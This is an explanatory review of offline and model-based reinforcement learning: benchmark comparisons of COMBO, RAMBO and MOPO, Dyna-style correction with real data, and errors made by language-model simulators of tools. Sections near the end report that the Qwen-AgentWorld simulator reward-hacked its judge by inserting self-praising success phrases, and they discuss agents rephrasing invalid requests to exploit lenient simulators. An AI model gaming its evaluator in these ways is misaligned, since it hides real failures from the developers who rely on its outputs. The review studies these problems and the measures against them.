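COMBO averaged 66.8 on the twelve D4RL movement datasets, while the original papers for MOPO and MOReL reported averages of 36.7 for MOPO and 64.4 for MOReL. Yu and colleagues chose COMBO's settings from logged data alone, but the earlier papers did not do this for their methods, so the comparison, if anything, favours MOPO and MOReL. COMBO's lead over MOReL is small, and MOReL did much better on data from untrained policies, averaging 38.8 against 21.2.

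Yu and colleagues attribute COMBO's advantage to poor uncertainty estimates. On the jumping and angled-running tasks, they fitted a line between MOPO's default estimate and the simulator's true error, and the estimate predicted the error badly. Lu and colleagues found that ensemble standard deviation tracks the error better, so the COMBO result is stronger evidence against MOPO's choice of estimate than against uncertainty penalties in general.

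### RAMBO trains the simulator against the policy

In April 2022, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, introduced a method that makes the simulator itself pessimistic. It first trains an ensemble on the log in the usual way and then alternates between two updates:

1. Update the policy to raise its value in the simulator, using short rollouts from logged states.
2. Update the simulator to lower the policy's value while still fitting the logged transitions.

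The second update minimises

λV − (average log-likelihood of the logged transitions),

where V is the policy's value in the simulator. In effect, it makes outcomes that are worse than expected more likely. In the puck example, a simulator trained on the expert log could change its prediction for a force of 10 from 100 cm to a fall without fitting the log any worse. The same change at a force of 7 would contradict the log, so the likelihood term would resist it.

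MOPO keeps the simulator's transitions and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, whereas RAMBO changes the predicted transitions and rewards. In theory, a policy's return in the worst simulator that fits the log closely is, with high probability, a lower bound on its real return. RAMBO searches for that simulator only approximately, by taking small steps towards it.

Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with the other methods in one table. The figures below are averages over the three bodies for each dataset type, and over six datasets for the maze task.

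| Dataset type | RAMBO | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 21.2 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 85.8 | 74.9 | 39.1 | 71.8 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Medium-replay | 83.5 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 77.4 | 62.4 |
| Medium-expert | 81.8 | 99.1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 102.3 | 99.6 |
| All twelve | 68.9 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Ant in a maze | 11.2 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 27.3 |

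The results broadly match the puck example. TD3+BC was worst on the random data, where there is no skilled behaviour to stay close to, and came second on the medium-expert data. RAMBO led on the medium and medium-replay data but trailed most of the others on medium-expert. Rigter and colleagues point out that copying the best tenth of the logged episodes can beat offline reinforcement learning when the logs are that good. In the mazes, MOPO and MOReL never scored, possibly because policies trained in a simulator act too aggressively and run into walls.

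RAMBO's lead is partly due to tuning. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset and reported the one that did best in the real environment. When they chose settings using the offline data, RAMBO's average fell to 65.5, about the same as COMBO, MOReL and CQL. The MOReL scores are identical to those in the 2020 MOReL paper, so they probably come from an older version of the datasets.

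Removing the adversarial updates lowered RAMBO's average from 68.9 to 57.9, still far above MOPO's 34.5. On some datasets, RAMBO worked best without adversarial training. Other parts of the implementation, such as starting the policy as a copy of the logged one, may therefore matter as much as the form of pessimism.

### Good scores with the wrong reward

Conservative methods can also score well because of the logs, as Li and colleagues found when they trained policies on zero, random and reversed rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents on movement and robot-arm tasks, using five offline algorithms that have no simulator.

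"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "survival instinct" for a pessimistic method's tendency to stay inside the data. In effect, the method maximises whatever reward is in the log while staying inside the data.

A grid world shows how pessimism can produce good behaviour from a wrong reward. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava, and the recording stops early whenever the agent touches lava. Episodes that reach the key continue, because the agent can stay there for ever. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about what follows a short recording, so it prefers the long episodes, which end at the key. It solved the task with all three wrong rewards tested. A policy that copied the log failed, because a sequence of actions that each appear in the log can still lead into the lava.

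The effect depended on the data:

- In most hopper and walker datasets, longer episodes have higher returns. Methods with a strong theoretical basis for their pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards when this link was strong.
- On data from expert policies, all five algorithms reached expert level on the half-cheetah and the walker, whichever reward they trained on.
- The medium-replay data for the hopper and walker contain many kinds of behaviour, so there are both good and bad ways to stay inside them. Wrong rewards generally led to worse policies there.
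- Every half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length reveals nothing about quality. Policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the log or a copy of it.

Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, to measure how much of its benchmark score comes from the data.

The half-cheetah scores are a better test of how well a method uses the reward, and they favour penalising uncertainty over staying close to logged behaviour. In the results that Rigter and colleagues report, MOPO, which penalises uncertainty, averaged 61.5 on the four half-cheetah datasets, and TD3+BC, which stays close to the log, averaged 48.7. MOPO did better on all but medium-expert. Across all twelve datasets, however, TD3+BC had a large lead. The half-cheetah is only one simulated body, and simulator errors may do less harm there because its episodes never end early. Even so,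 part of TD3+BC's overall lead seems to come from tasks where staying close to the log is already a good strategy.

### What the choice means for language agents

Two standard ways of training language agents are forms of behaviour regularisation. Supervised training on logged trajectories teaches the model to reproduce the recorded actions, so it is behaviour cloning. Developers can improve the result by keeping only the successful trajectories. The other is reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, which maximises

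reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

Both approaches take little computation, and neither needs a simulator or an estimate of its errors. Wu and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate the logged policy, but a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the training program can compute the divergence directly from the two models' probabilities.

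The penalty keeps an agent close to the logged behaviour only if the reference model behaves similarly. If the reference is a general model that has never trained on the logged trajectories, the penalty keeps the agent close to that model's behaviour instead. That behaviour may include actions that the logs don't cover and that a simulator trained on the logs predicts badly.

The KL divergence also measures changes in text rather than in consequences. Suppose the reference model lists the files in a folder 99 per cent of the time and deletes them 1 per cent of the time. A policy that always deletes them incurs a penalty of 4.6β for that choice. A policy that rewords 100 tokens of its reasoning, with an average divergence of 0.1 per token, incurs a penalty of 10β, even if it runs the same command. An uncertainty penalty on the simulator's prediction could leave the rewording unpenalised, provided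 that the uncertainty estimate depends on the command and not on the reasoning that led to it.

The main drawback of staying close to logged behaviour is that it limits improvement. If the logs come from a weak agent, or never show a faster way to complete a task, a strong penalty for departing from them keeps the new agent near that behaviour. Weakening the penalty lets the agent try other actions, but if it is training in a simulator, it can then exploit the simulator's errors. Real feedback could show which new actions work.

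The survival-instinct result also suggests that choosing the logs carefully could matter as much as choosing the penalty. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from logs for simulated safety tasks, then trained policies with ordinary pessimistic methods. These policies performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods, although one group of tasks remained difficult. Developers could also remove trajectories in which an agent deleted data or bought the wrong item, but this would help only if the agent can complete its tasks using the behaviour that remains.

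Copying logged behaviour may fail where an operator stopped an agent just before it did damage, because the log contains the steps leading towards the damage but not the damage. Supervised training would teach the agent those steps, while a pessimistic method that accounts for the consequences of those steps could learn to avoid them.

The comparisons of TD3+BC, COMBO, RAMBO, MOPO and MOReL all come from simulated bodies and robots, where actions are short lists of numbers, so they don't show whether a divergence penalty or an uncertainty penalty would work better for an agent that uses websites, terminals or tools. A direct test would train the same language model in the same simulator with each penalty, using both logs of skilled but narrow behaviour and logs of weak but varied behaviour. It would then score the agents in a real sandbox. Repeating the training with wrong rewards would show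 how much of each score came from the logs.

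## How does real data correct learned models in control and robotics?

Uncertainty penalties, short rollouts and keeping the policy close to the logged data limit the harm from a simulator's errors, but new data from the real environment can correct them. Usually, the policy collects data in the real environment, the simulator trains on that data, the policy trains in the updated simulator, and the cycle repeats. This works well to stop the policy from exploiting simulator errors, but it requires real trials, some of which will fail.

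### Acting, updating and training in a loop

Around 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, called this loop Dyna. He tested it on a navigation task, where the program learned from real steps, built a model of the world from them and planned routes with that model as it improved. In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the simulator is a table. Rhodes (2020), in *RL*, a set of lecture notes, gives the steps:

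1. Choose an action in the current state and take it in the real environment.
2. Update the action's estimated value from the real reward and next state.
3. Store that reward and next state in the table as the prediction for this state and action.
4. Pick a state seen earlier and an action already tried there, look up the prediction, and update the value as if the step had just happened. Repeat this n times, then return to step 1.

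MBPO has the same structure, with neural networks in place of the table.

A later paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes the learned models as "ofttimes incorrect". The loop works despite these errors because a policy goes where the simulator predicts the most reward. If the prediction is too high, the real outcome reveals the error and is added to the training data.

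In the puck example, the simulator trained on the expert log, where the strongest push was 7.2, predicts that a force of 10 sends the puck 100 cm. The policy tries it, and the puck falls off the table. Suppose that each retrained simulator places the edge halfway between the strongest push that stayed on the table and the weakest that fell. The policy then tries forces of about 8.6, 7.9 and 7.55, which all fail, and then 7.375, which moves the puck 74 cm. Retraining on each failure removes an error that the policy was exploiting, and the fifth push moves the puck farther than any push in the log.

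Simulator errors that make an action look worse than it is can last. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a force of 7.3 would knock the puck off, the policy would avoid that force and never collect the data that could correct the prediction. Dyna-Q+, which Rhodes also describes, counters this by adding a bonus to the simulated reward of actions that the policy has not tried for a long time. This is the opposite of an uncertainty penalty, and it makes sense only when the policy can try those actions in the real environment.

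### What the loop costs

The loop exposes an optimistic error by having the policy act on it in the real environment, so the mistake must not do serious damage there. A fallen puck does no harm, but if a driving simulator overrates a car's brakes, the car may have to come close to a crash before the error appears in the data. Slow systems allow few rounds of correction. A policy that sets a greenhouse's planting schedule might get one result per season.

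Weiser and Lima, in *An Integrated Learning, Planning and Reacting Algorithm Applied to a Real Mobile Robot*, ran Dyna on a mobile robot that detected obstacles by sonar. For robot arms, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, list safety, the effort of resetting the scene and the number of trials needed as the main obstacles to learning on a real robot. They also estimate that recording 200 successful demonstrations takes a person about two working days.

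### Teaching a robot simulator about failure

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds of the loop on a real robot arm. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their simulator, Ctrl-World, generates video of what the robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. The five tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle.

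One argument is that robot simulators are too optimistic because they learn mostly from demonstrations, which nearly always succeed. A simulator trained on many grasps that hold and few that slip will tend to show the object in the gripper even when the movement would have missed it.

To test this, they replayed recorded movements in two versions of the simulator, one trained on expert demonstrations of the tasks and the other also trained on the policy's own real rollouts, including failures. They then compared the predicted and real outcomes in 50 clips where the robot touched an object.

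| Extra training data | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

The simulator trained only on demonstrations showed more than half of the real failures as successes. Adding the policy's rollouts to the training data nearly eliminated this error, but the simulator then showed two more real successes as failures. The change is still worthwhile for training a policy, because a false success teaches the policy a movement that does not work, which is worse than wasting a simulated rollout on a missed success.

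Each round of VLAW has four steps:

1. Run the policy 50 times on each task with the real robot, and have a person label each attempt as a success or failure.
2. Retrain the simulator on all the real rollouts so far, mixed with its original training data so that it doesn't forget other situations.
3. Run the policy in the simulator to produce 500 rollouts per task, starting from real camera images. A second model watches each video and judges whether the task succeeded.
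4. Train the policy to imitate the successful rollouts, both real and simulated.

The base policy succeeded in 46 per cent of trials, so about 135 of the first 250 real rollouts would have been failures. These are more useful than a random collection of mistakes because they come from the policy being trained, and so give the simulator data on what happens in the situations that policy reaches.

The judge in step 3 also needed correcting. When Guo and colleagues prompted it for a plain yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts in a hand-labelled sample. They therefore accepted a rollout only if the judge's probability for "yes" was above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false successes.

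The table gives the success rate on the real robot, averaged over the five tasks. The comparison method skips the simulator and imitates only the successful real rollouts.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Successful real rollouts only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| VLAW, real and simulated rollouts | 74.4% | 86.8% |

Real data alone raised VLAW's success rate by 29.2 percentage points, and simulated rollouts added another 11.6, for a total of 40.8. The simulated rollouts also reduced the number of real trials needed, since VLAW did about as well after 50 real rollouts per task as the comparison method did after 100.

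Guo and colleagues did not train a policy in the uncorrected simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 11.6 points depends on the simulator having learned from failures. The policy also had little opportunity to exploit the simulator because it only imitated successful examples of its own behaviour. Guo and colleagues interpret this as approximate reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A method that searched harder for simulated reward would test the corrected simulator more severely.

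### Using real data to anchor the policy

Shi and colleagues use real data to correct the policy rather than the simulator, which they adjusted only once. They tuned the simulated robot's joints until its movements stayed within about 2 cm of a recorded real movement, then kept the simulator fixed. The simulator is a hand-built physics program, so its errors come from what its builders left out or approximated, and more training data would not automatically remove them.

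Training has two stages. The policy first learns to imitate 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. It then practises in the simulator with reinforcement learning, while every update also pulls it towards the real demonstrations. The second stage minimises

loss from simulated reward + β × imitation error on real demonstrations,

where β sets the strength of the pull. This is behaviour regularisation, as in TD3+BC, except that the reward comes from simulated scenes and the imitation term from real camera images.

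Two vision-language-action (VLA) models, OpenVLA and π0.5, were tested on a real robot arm that had to pick and place objects, push a cube, and open and close a drawer.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| Adding practice in the simulator, anchored to real data | 64.0% | 66.1% |

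The largest gain was for π0.5 on the drawer-opening task, where success rose from 10 to 65 per cent. That figure comes from 20 trials of a single trained policy. Imitating rollouts from a strong simulated policy, with a similar amount of simulated data, reached only 20 per cent, so most of the gain on this task seems to come from the practice itself.

Without real data in either stage, π0.5 succeeded at picking and placing 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for the full method. This gap can't be attributed to simulator exploitation alone, because the simulated scenes also looked different from the real ones. On two tasks, real success generally rose with simulated success during training, which suggests that the anchored policy was learning skills that carry over to the real world.

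The anchor needs no further real trials once the demonstrations exist, so the robot never has to act on the simulator's mistakes during training. With 20 real demonstrations, the method opened the drawer more reliably than imitation of 200. But someone has to build the simulator, which took about a working day for the four tasks. This simulator handles only rigid objects, whereas VLAW's tasks included a tissue and the pages of a book. An anchor also leaves the simulator's errors in place, so the policy can still exploit them in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

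### Relaxing pessimism when real data arrive

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy during offline training, when nobody can check the simulator's predictions. Once the policy can act for real, the penalty discourages the actions that real trials could check. Removing all caution at once, however, may lead to a burst of bad actions.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how much caution a policy should start with. Its "real" environment is again a physics engine, which simulates the bodies in D4RL. On four logged datasets, the researchers trained an optimistic policy, which mainly pursued predicted reward, and a pessimistic one, which mainly stayed where the learned simulator's predictions had low uncertainty. Both then trained for another 100,000 steps in the physics engine. In half of the tests, the researchers changed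 the environment by raising gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increasing friction, adding noise and altering the reward.

| Real environment | Optimistic start | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the log | 57.2 | 86.2 |
| Changed | 68.2 | 33.8 |

Caution helped when the logged data still matched the environment. When the environment had changed, the simulator's confidence was misleading, and staying in familiar regions limited the policy's performance. The averages don't show one near tie, on the half-cheetah's medium-replay data in the changed environment, where the scores were 54.5 and 53.0.

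Since nobody knows in advance how far the real environment will differ from the log, the proposed method, HiP3, postpones the choice:

1. Train an ensemble on the log and estimate uncertainty u much as MOPO does.
2. Give every simulated step two scores, the predicted reward and a certainty score exp(−u/1.5), which is 1 when u is 0 and about 0.37 when u is 1.5. Train 100 policies that strike different balances between the two, sharing one training budget.
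3. Run each policy once in the real environment and keep the best five.
4. Before every real step, choose one of the five according to the current state. Then update that policy on real transitions and one-step simulated rollouts, and retrain the simulator at regular intervals.

Step 4 makes its choice with a contextual bandit, a simple rule that estimates how much immediate reward each policy will bring in the current situation. The bandit adds a bonus for policies it has seldom tried in similar states. As in Dyna-Q+, uncertainty raises a policy's score, because running the policy in the real environment will soon test the estimate.

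In the changed environments, HiP3 averaged 77.3 over twelve datasets. A version with a single policy averaged 64.0, and MBPO, which started without the logged data, averaged 59.4. HiP3's most-used policy accounted for 42 per cent of the steps on average, so HiP3 did not rely on a single level of caution.

Step 3 uses real trials that the 100,000-step budget does not include. Testing 100 policies for up to 500 steps each can add as many as 50,000 steps. When the researchers ranked the policies without any new real trials, the average on four datasets fell only from 82.1 to 78.4, so the extra trials do not explain HiP3's lead.

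In the unchanged environment, HiP3 averaged 88.6 and MBPO 71.9. But on the medium-expert data, HiP3 averaged 92.9, while AWAC, which uses no simulator, reached 107.3. As in purely offline training, a simulator adds little when the logged data already includes expert behaviour.

The benefit of real data also depends on how thoroughly the simulator is trained on it. Lowering the setting for the length of each simulator training round from 5 to 1 reduced the average score from 82.1 to 39.2, while raising it to 10 made almost no difference.

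HiP3's policies also got worse before they improved. Over 24 runs, the median time to return to the starting performance was 12,000 real steps, and the slowest run took 38,000. For a robot that takes ten actions a second, 12,000 steps is 20 minutes of worse behaviour, not counting resets. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period, or delaying aggressive updates.

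## Do language-model simulators err towards success, and do agents exploit it?

VLAW's robot simulator showed more than half of real failures as successes until its training data included failures. Language-model simulators can make the same mistake, but the evidence is mixed. When frontier models can read a tool's code and the current state, they almost never let a failing call change the state. More often, they leave out changes that a successful call should make, and sometimes they reject calls that the real tool accepts. The bias towards success is clearer in simulators that work without the code or were trained only on calls that change something. There is much less evidence that agents learn to exploit these errors.

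### A refund that should have failed

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and an agent calls the refund tool for an order that is 45 days old. The real tool returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. If a simulator marks the order as refunded, that step is a *lenient transition*, because the action succeeds where the real environment would have refused it. If the simulator returns a message that the refund went through, that is a *hallucinated success*, even if the simulated order record does not change.

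The two usually occur together, because many language-model simulators keep no record of the state except the conversation. Once the conversation contains the words "Refund issued", later responses tend to treat the order as refunded. A policy trained on such steps earns reward for calls that would fail in the real system, and never needs to learn to check an order's date.

### What EnvSimBench tested

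Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured simulator errors in software whose true behaviour they could compute. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini used the tools of 191 small programs, such as a fund management system and a login system, for up to 30 steps each. For every call, the researchers recorded the tool's message and the state before and after. They then chose 400 calls from 167 of the programs:

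- 20 calls that failed;
- 80 calls that succeeded without changing the state;
- 300 calls that changed between 1 and 12 items in the state.

Each model received the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. It had to predict the tool's message and list every change to the state. A program applied the listed changes to the old state, and both the resulting state and the message had to match the true ones exactly.

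The table shows results for seven frontier models without extended reasoning. All columns except the last give the percentage of calls with a fully correct new state.

| Model | No change due | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All state-changing calls | Correct message, state-changing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 10.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 | 23.0 | 64.3 |
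| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 22.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 22.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 | 21.3 | 81.7 |

The first column is weak evidence that these models are not lenient, because a model that always predicted no change would score 100 per cent there. Such a model would score 25 per cent over all 400 calls, and the seven models scored between 32.5 and 42.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that many of them listed no changes for calls that should have changed five or more items.

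The 20 failing calls test leniency directly, and no model changed the state on any of them. With so few calls, though, a model that wrongly changed the state on 14 per cent of failing calls would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 20 right. Models also hallucinated success at least once, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the message "Workout scheduled successfully" for a call that had failed, although it listed no change to the state.

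Scores fell steeply as the number of state changes in a call rose. The models got the new state right on 36 to 72 per cent of calls with one change, but none got above 4 per cent with five. Scores recovered somewhat at seven changes because some of those calls make the same kind of change many times, such as blocking every date in a range. In a second test with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12, scores were 53 to 81 per cent at one change and 1 to 6 per cent at five. Extended reasoning helped little, and models using it got 19 to 25 per cent of the state-changing calls in the original test right.

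### The right message with the wrong state

One call in the benchmark checks a one-time password and should update five fields, including a flag for successful verification, the verification time and a mark that the password has been used. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all predicted the exact message but left out the verification flag and time. GPT-5.4 got the message wrong and listed no changes.

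Omissions like these can make later transitions too lenient. If a simulator never marks the password as used, an agent could use it again a few steps later, which the real system may refuse. The benchmark scores each call on its own, starting from a correct state, so it does not measure how often this would happen.

An agent often can't detect such errors, because it sees only the message. Liu and colleagues report that, in calls with three or more changes where the predicted state was wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got the message exactly right 50 to 64 per cent of the time. Their breakdown by number of changes implies higher figures for two of the models, at least 75 per cent for GLM-5 and 69 per cent for GPT-5.4.

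The harm this does depends on how the agent earns its reward. If a checker reads the simulated state at the end of a task, changes missing from that state can make a correct series of calls look like a failure. If the reward depends only on the messages, a missing change may do no harm until a later call needs it.

Few of the messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 exactly matched the real tool's, mainly because the models often returned only the text of a message without its structured wrapper. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two models may be safer simulators, because developers can notice a mismatch and realize that something is wrong. However, developers need the real tool's message to find a mismatch, and they don't have it when a simulator replaces the tool.

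Exact matching also makes the models look worse than they are. Between 23 and 28 per cent of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes involved a value that exists only when the code runs, such as the current time. In the password example, Qwen3.5-397B found all five fields but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, an error that would affect few agents.

### Invented refusals

Simulators also reject valid input. In one sample, an agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, and the real tool stored them all. Four of the six models that Liu and colleagues describe in detail rejected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates recorded within one minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. None of these rules was in the code.

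In another sample, the agent marked a task as complete when the state showed it was in progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro because another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 because the task did not exist. Many real task managers have checks like these, so the models probably relied on what such software usually does rather than on the code and state they had received.

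If the simulator invents a refusal, the policy can learn to avoid an action that works, though it can't earn false reward from the refusal. In the wildlife example, it might learn to leave out observations or to change correct latitudes until the simulator accepts them.

### Failing calls without the tool's code

EnvSimBench makes the simulator's job easier than it is in most agent training. It gives the model the full current state, so the model doesn't have to infer it from earlier messages, and the code, which contains the rules that decide whether a call fails. Every call also starts from a recorded state, so an error in one prediction can't carry over to the next. In the refund example, a simulator without the state and code would have to find the order date in an earlier message and guess the shop's returns policy.

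The error-handling check in *Qwen-AgentWorld* is closer to that situation. The simulator is given the earlier interaction, a description of the available actions and sometimes a description of the initial state. The Qwen team selected steps where the real environment was certain to return an error, such as deleting a file that does not exist or writing to a read-only folder. A small program then checked whether the simulator's response contained a suitable error, and a language model filtered out wrong answers that the program might accept.

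The table gives the percentage of these steps that each model handled correctly. The two Qwen-AgentWorld simulators are Qwen3.5 models trained further on real trajectories.

| Model | Tool calls | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 65.4 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
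| MiniMax-M2.7 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 77.8 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.6 | 65.7 | 56.7 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 75.7 | 77.7 | 62.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 68.9 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 95.2 | 84.3 | 53.0 |

Even GPT-5.4 missed 11 to 35 per cent of the errors, depending on the type of environment. These rates are upper limits on hallucinated success for these steps, because a simulator can also fail the check by producing the wrong kind of error or garbled output.

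Training on real trajectories raised both Qwen models' scores on this check in all six environments and doubled the smaller model's score in software engineering. However, the check contains only failing calls, so a simulator could score well by returning errors too often. This makes the smaller model's 95.2 per cent on Android hard to interpret, especially since training lowered its Android scores for following instructions and keeping track of earlier steps. A fair measure of leniency also needs valid calls, so that wrongly returning an error lowers the score.

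### A simulator that learned to praise itself

Training can also bias simulators towards success. The last stage of training for the Qwen-AgentWorld simulators was reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from a language model that scored each predicted response from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to add phrases that raised its score without making its predictions more accurate, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. In both cases the simulator was reward hacking its judge.

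Such a phrase does little harm after an action that really succeeded, but after one that should have failed, it would turn an error into a hallucinated success, and an agent training in that simulator would learn from it. The Qwen team describe this tendency but don't report how often it appeared or whether it followed failing actions.

They used three measures against it:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives either no reward or full reward.
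- The judge's instructions separate content that must match the real output exactly from content that only has to be plausible, such as a process number. Self-praise earns nothing where an exact match is required.
- The training program passes only the predicted response to the judge, without the simulator's reasoning.

The first measure may be fairly weak. The Qwen team combine the judge's score and the program's result, each out of 25 points, in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighting, failing the program's check lowers the combined score by 2.5 points. A phrase that raised the judge's average rating by 0.6 on the five-point scale would add 2.7 points, more than offsetting the loss.

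### Can data filtering teach leniency?

Developers usually clean logs before training a simulator on them, and some of the records they remove are failures. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team applied several filters:

- Agents sometimes get stuck in a cycle of bad output, error and retry. The team skip these steps but keep the state, so that the next valid step has the right history.
- In the Android, web and desktop data, they remove steps where the screen did not change. Most of these come from slow systems, and they could teach the simulator to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does.
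- They also discard whole trajectories from these environments if a failure such as an HTTP error or a missing state file broke the link between actions and results.

Each filter has a good reason, but it is a plausible inference that together they could make the simulator too lenient. A click on a greyed-out button changes nothing, and neither does a click on a frozen page, so if a filter removes both, the simulator gets fewer examples of actions that have no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 logged actions fail and the filters remove 15 of them. The simulator then trains on 85 actions, of which 5 fail, a failure rate of about 6 per cent instead of 20. When the history does not show whether an action will work, the simulator will predict success too often.

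Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the state. On the 100 test calls that should have changed nothing, it got none of the messages right. It wrote the kind of success message that follows a change, even where the real tool had returned an error. It still predicted the state correctly on 96 per cent of these calls, so most of its false successes were in the messages. Their training data were more selective than the Qwen team's, because they left out every failed call.

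The Qwen team's results are evidence against this. Error handling improved after training in all six environments, and the largest gains for the 397-billion-parameter model were on Android and the web, where the filter for unchanged screens applied. The filters therefore did not stop the simulator from learning about errors. But the scores might have risen further without them, and a check for error messages would reveal little about clicks that silently do nothing. Training two simulators on the same logs, one with the filters and one without, would show whether the filters limit what a simulator learns about errors.

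Selection can also happen before anyone cleans the data. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of producing training data for agents by starting with a successful series of tool calls and then writing a user request to match it. They call the result a bias towards "happy paths", because cases such as a payment that fails for lack of funds rarely appear. They are concerned with agents, but a simulator trained on the same trajectories would also have few refusals to learn from.

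### Have agents exploited lenient simulators?

Proving that a policy exploits its simulator requires showing that the policy trained in the simulator, that its simulated reward is well above what the same behaviour earns in the real environment, and that a specific simulator error explains the difference. Ha and Schmidhuber showed all three with their Doom controller, which learned to stop simulated monsters from firing.

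EnvSimBench and the error-handling check show that simulators make errors, but not whether agents exploit them, because no agent trained in those simulators. The self-praise result shows learned exploitation, but by the simulator rather than an agent.

*From Word to World* tests this more directly by replaying simulated plans in the real environments. The average success rate fell by about 8 percentage points in TextWorld and changed by less than 2 points in the other three environments. The simulator was therefore clearly too optimistic only in TextWorld. The agents had not trained in the simulator, so the gap there reflects its optimism and not an exploit they had learned.

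Training could widen such a gap, because a policy can search for the rare cases where a simulator is lenient. Suppose a simulator accepts an invalid refund request 5 per cent of the time, depending on its wording. If each rewording has an independent chance, an agent that tries 20 versions succeeds 64 per cent of the time. It would earn more reward by learning to rephrase invalid requests than by learning the returns policy. This is the same effect as picking the best of many noisy predictions, so a low rate of leniency on logged calls does not guarantee a low rate on the calls that a trained agent makes.

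The Qwen team considered whether their agents had improved by exploiting the simulator, or because instructions to the simulator gave away the answers. They argue that tests in real environments, on tasks unlike those in training, rule out both explanations. Some agents did improve in those tests, so they learned something useful. But an agent can also exploit simulator errors in the same training run, so the improvement may be smaller than it would have been with an accurate simulator. Comparing an agent's simulated and real success rates throughout training would show how much exploitation took place.

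### Making the simulator refuse when it should

The simplest way to reduce leniency inside the simulator is to store the state outside the language model. At every step, the model receives the current state and lists the changes, and a program applies them, as in EnvSimBench. The model then does not have to keep track of the fact that an order is 45 days old. The changes can still be wrong, however. Frontier models got the full new state wrong on at least 75 per cent of state-changing calls, even when given the state and code, and the program would carry those mistakes into later steps.

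Rules that the model can't override are a stronger protection. Zeng and colleagues use a real database in place of a language-model simulator. A language model writes business rules and turns them into triggers, code that the database runs whenever a program tries to change a record. If a change breaks a rule, the database rejects it and returns an error that names the rule. Other triggers make the changes that must follow a valid action, such as reducing the stock after a sale. The models in EnvSimBench often left out side effects of this kind.

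Code can also let invalid changes through. Zeng and colleagues point out that when each function enforces its own rules, one missing or inconsistent check is enough. In the refund example, a programmer might check the date in the refund function but forget to check it in a function that edits orders. A trigger on the orders table checks the date in both cases. The language model could still write the wrong rule into the trigger, so a second model compares the triggers with the written rules, and the process continues only if the database accepts the code.

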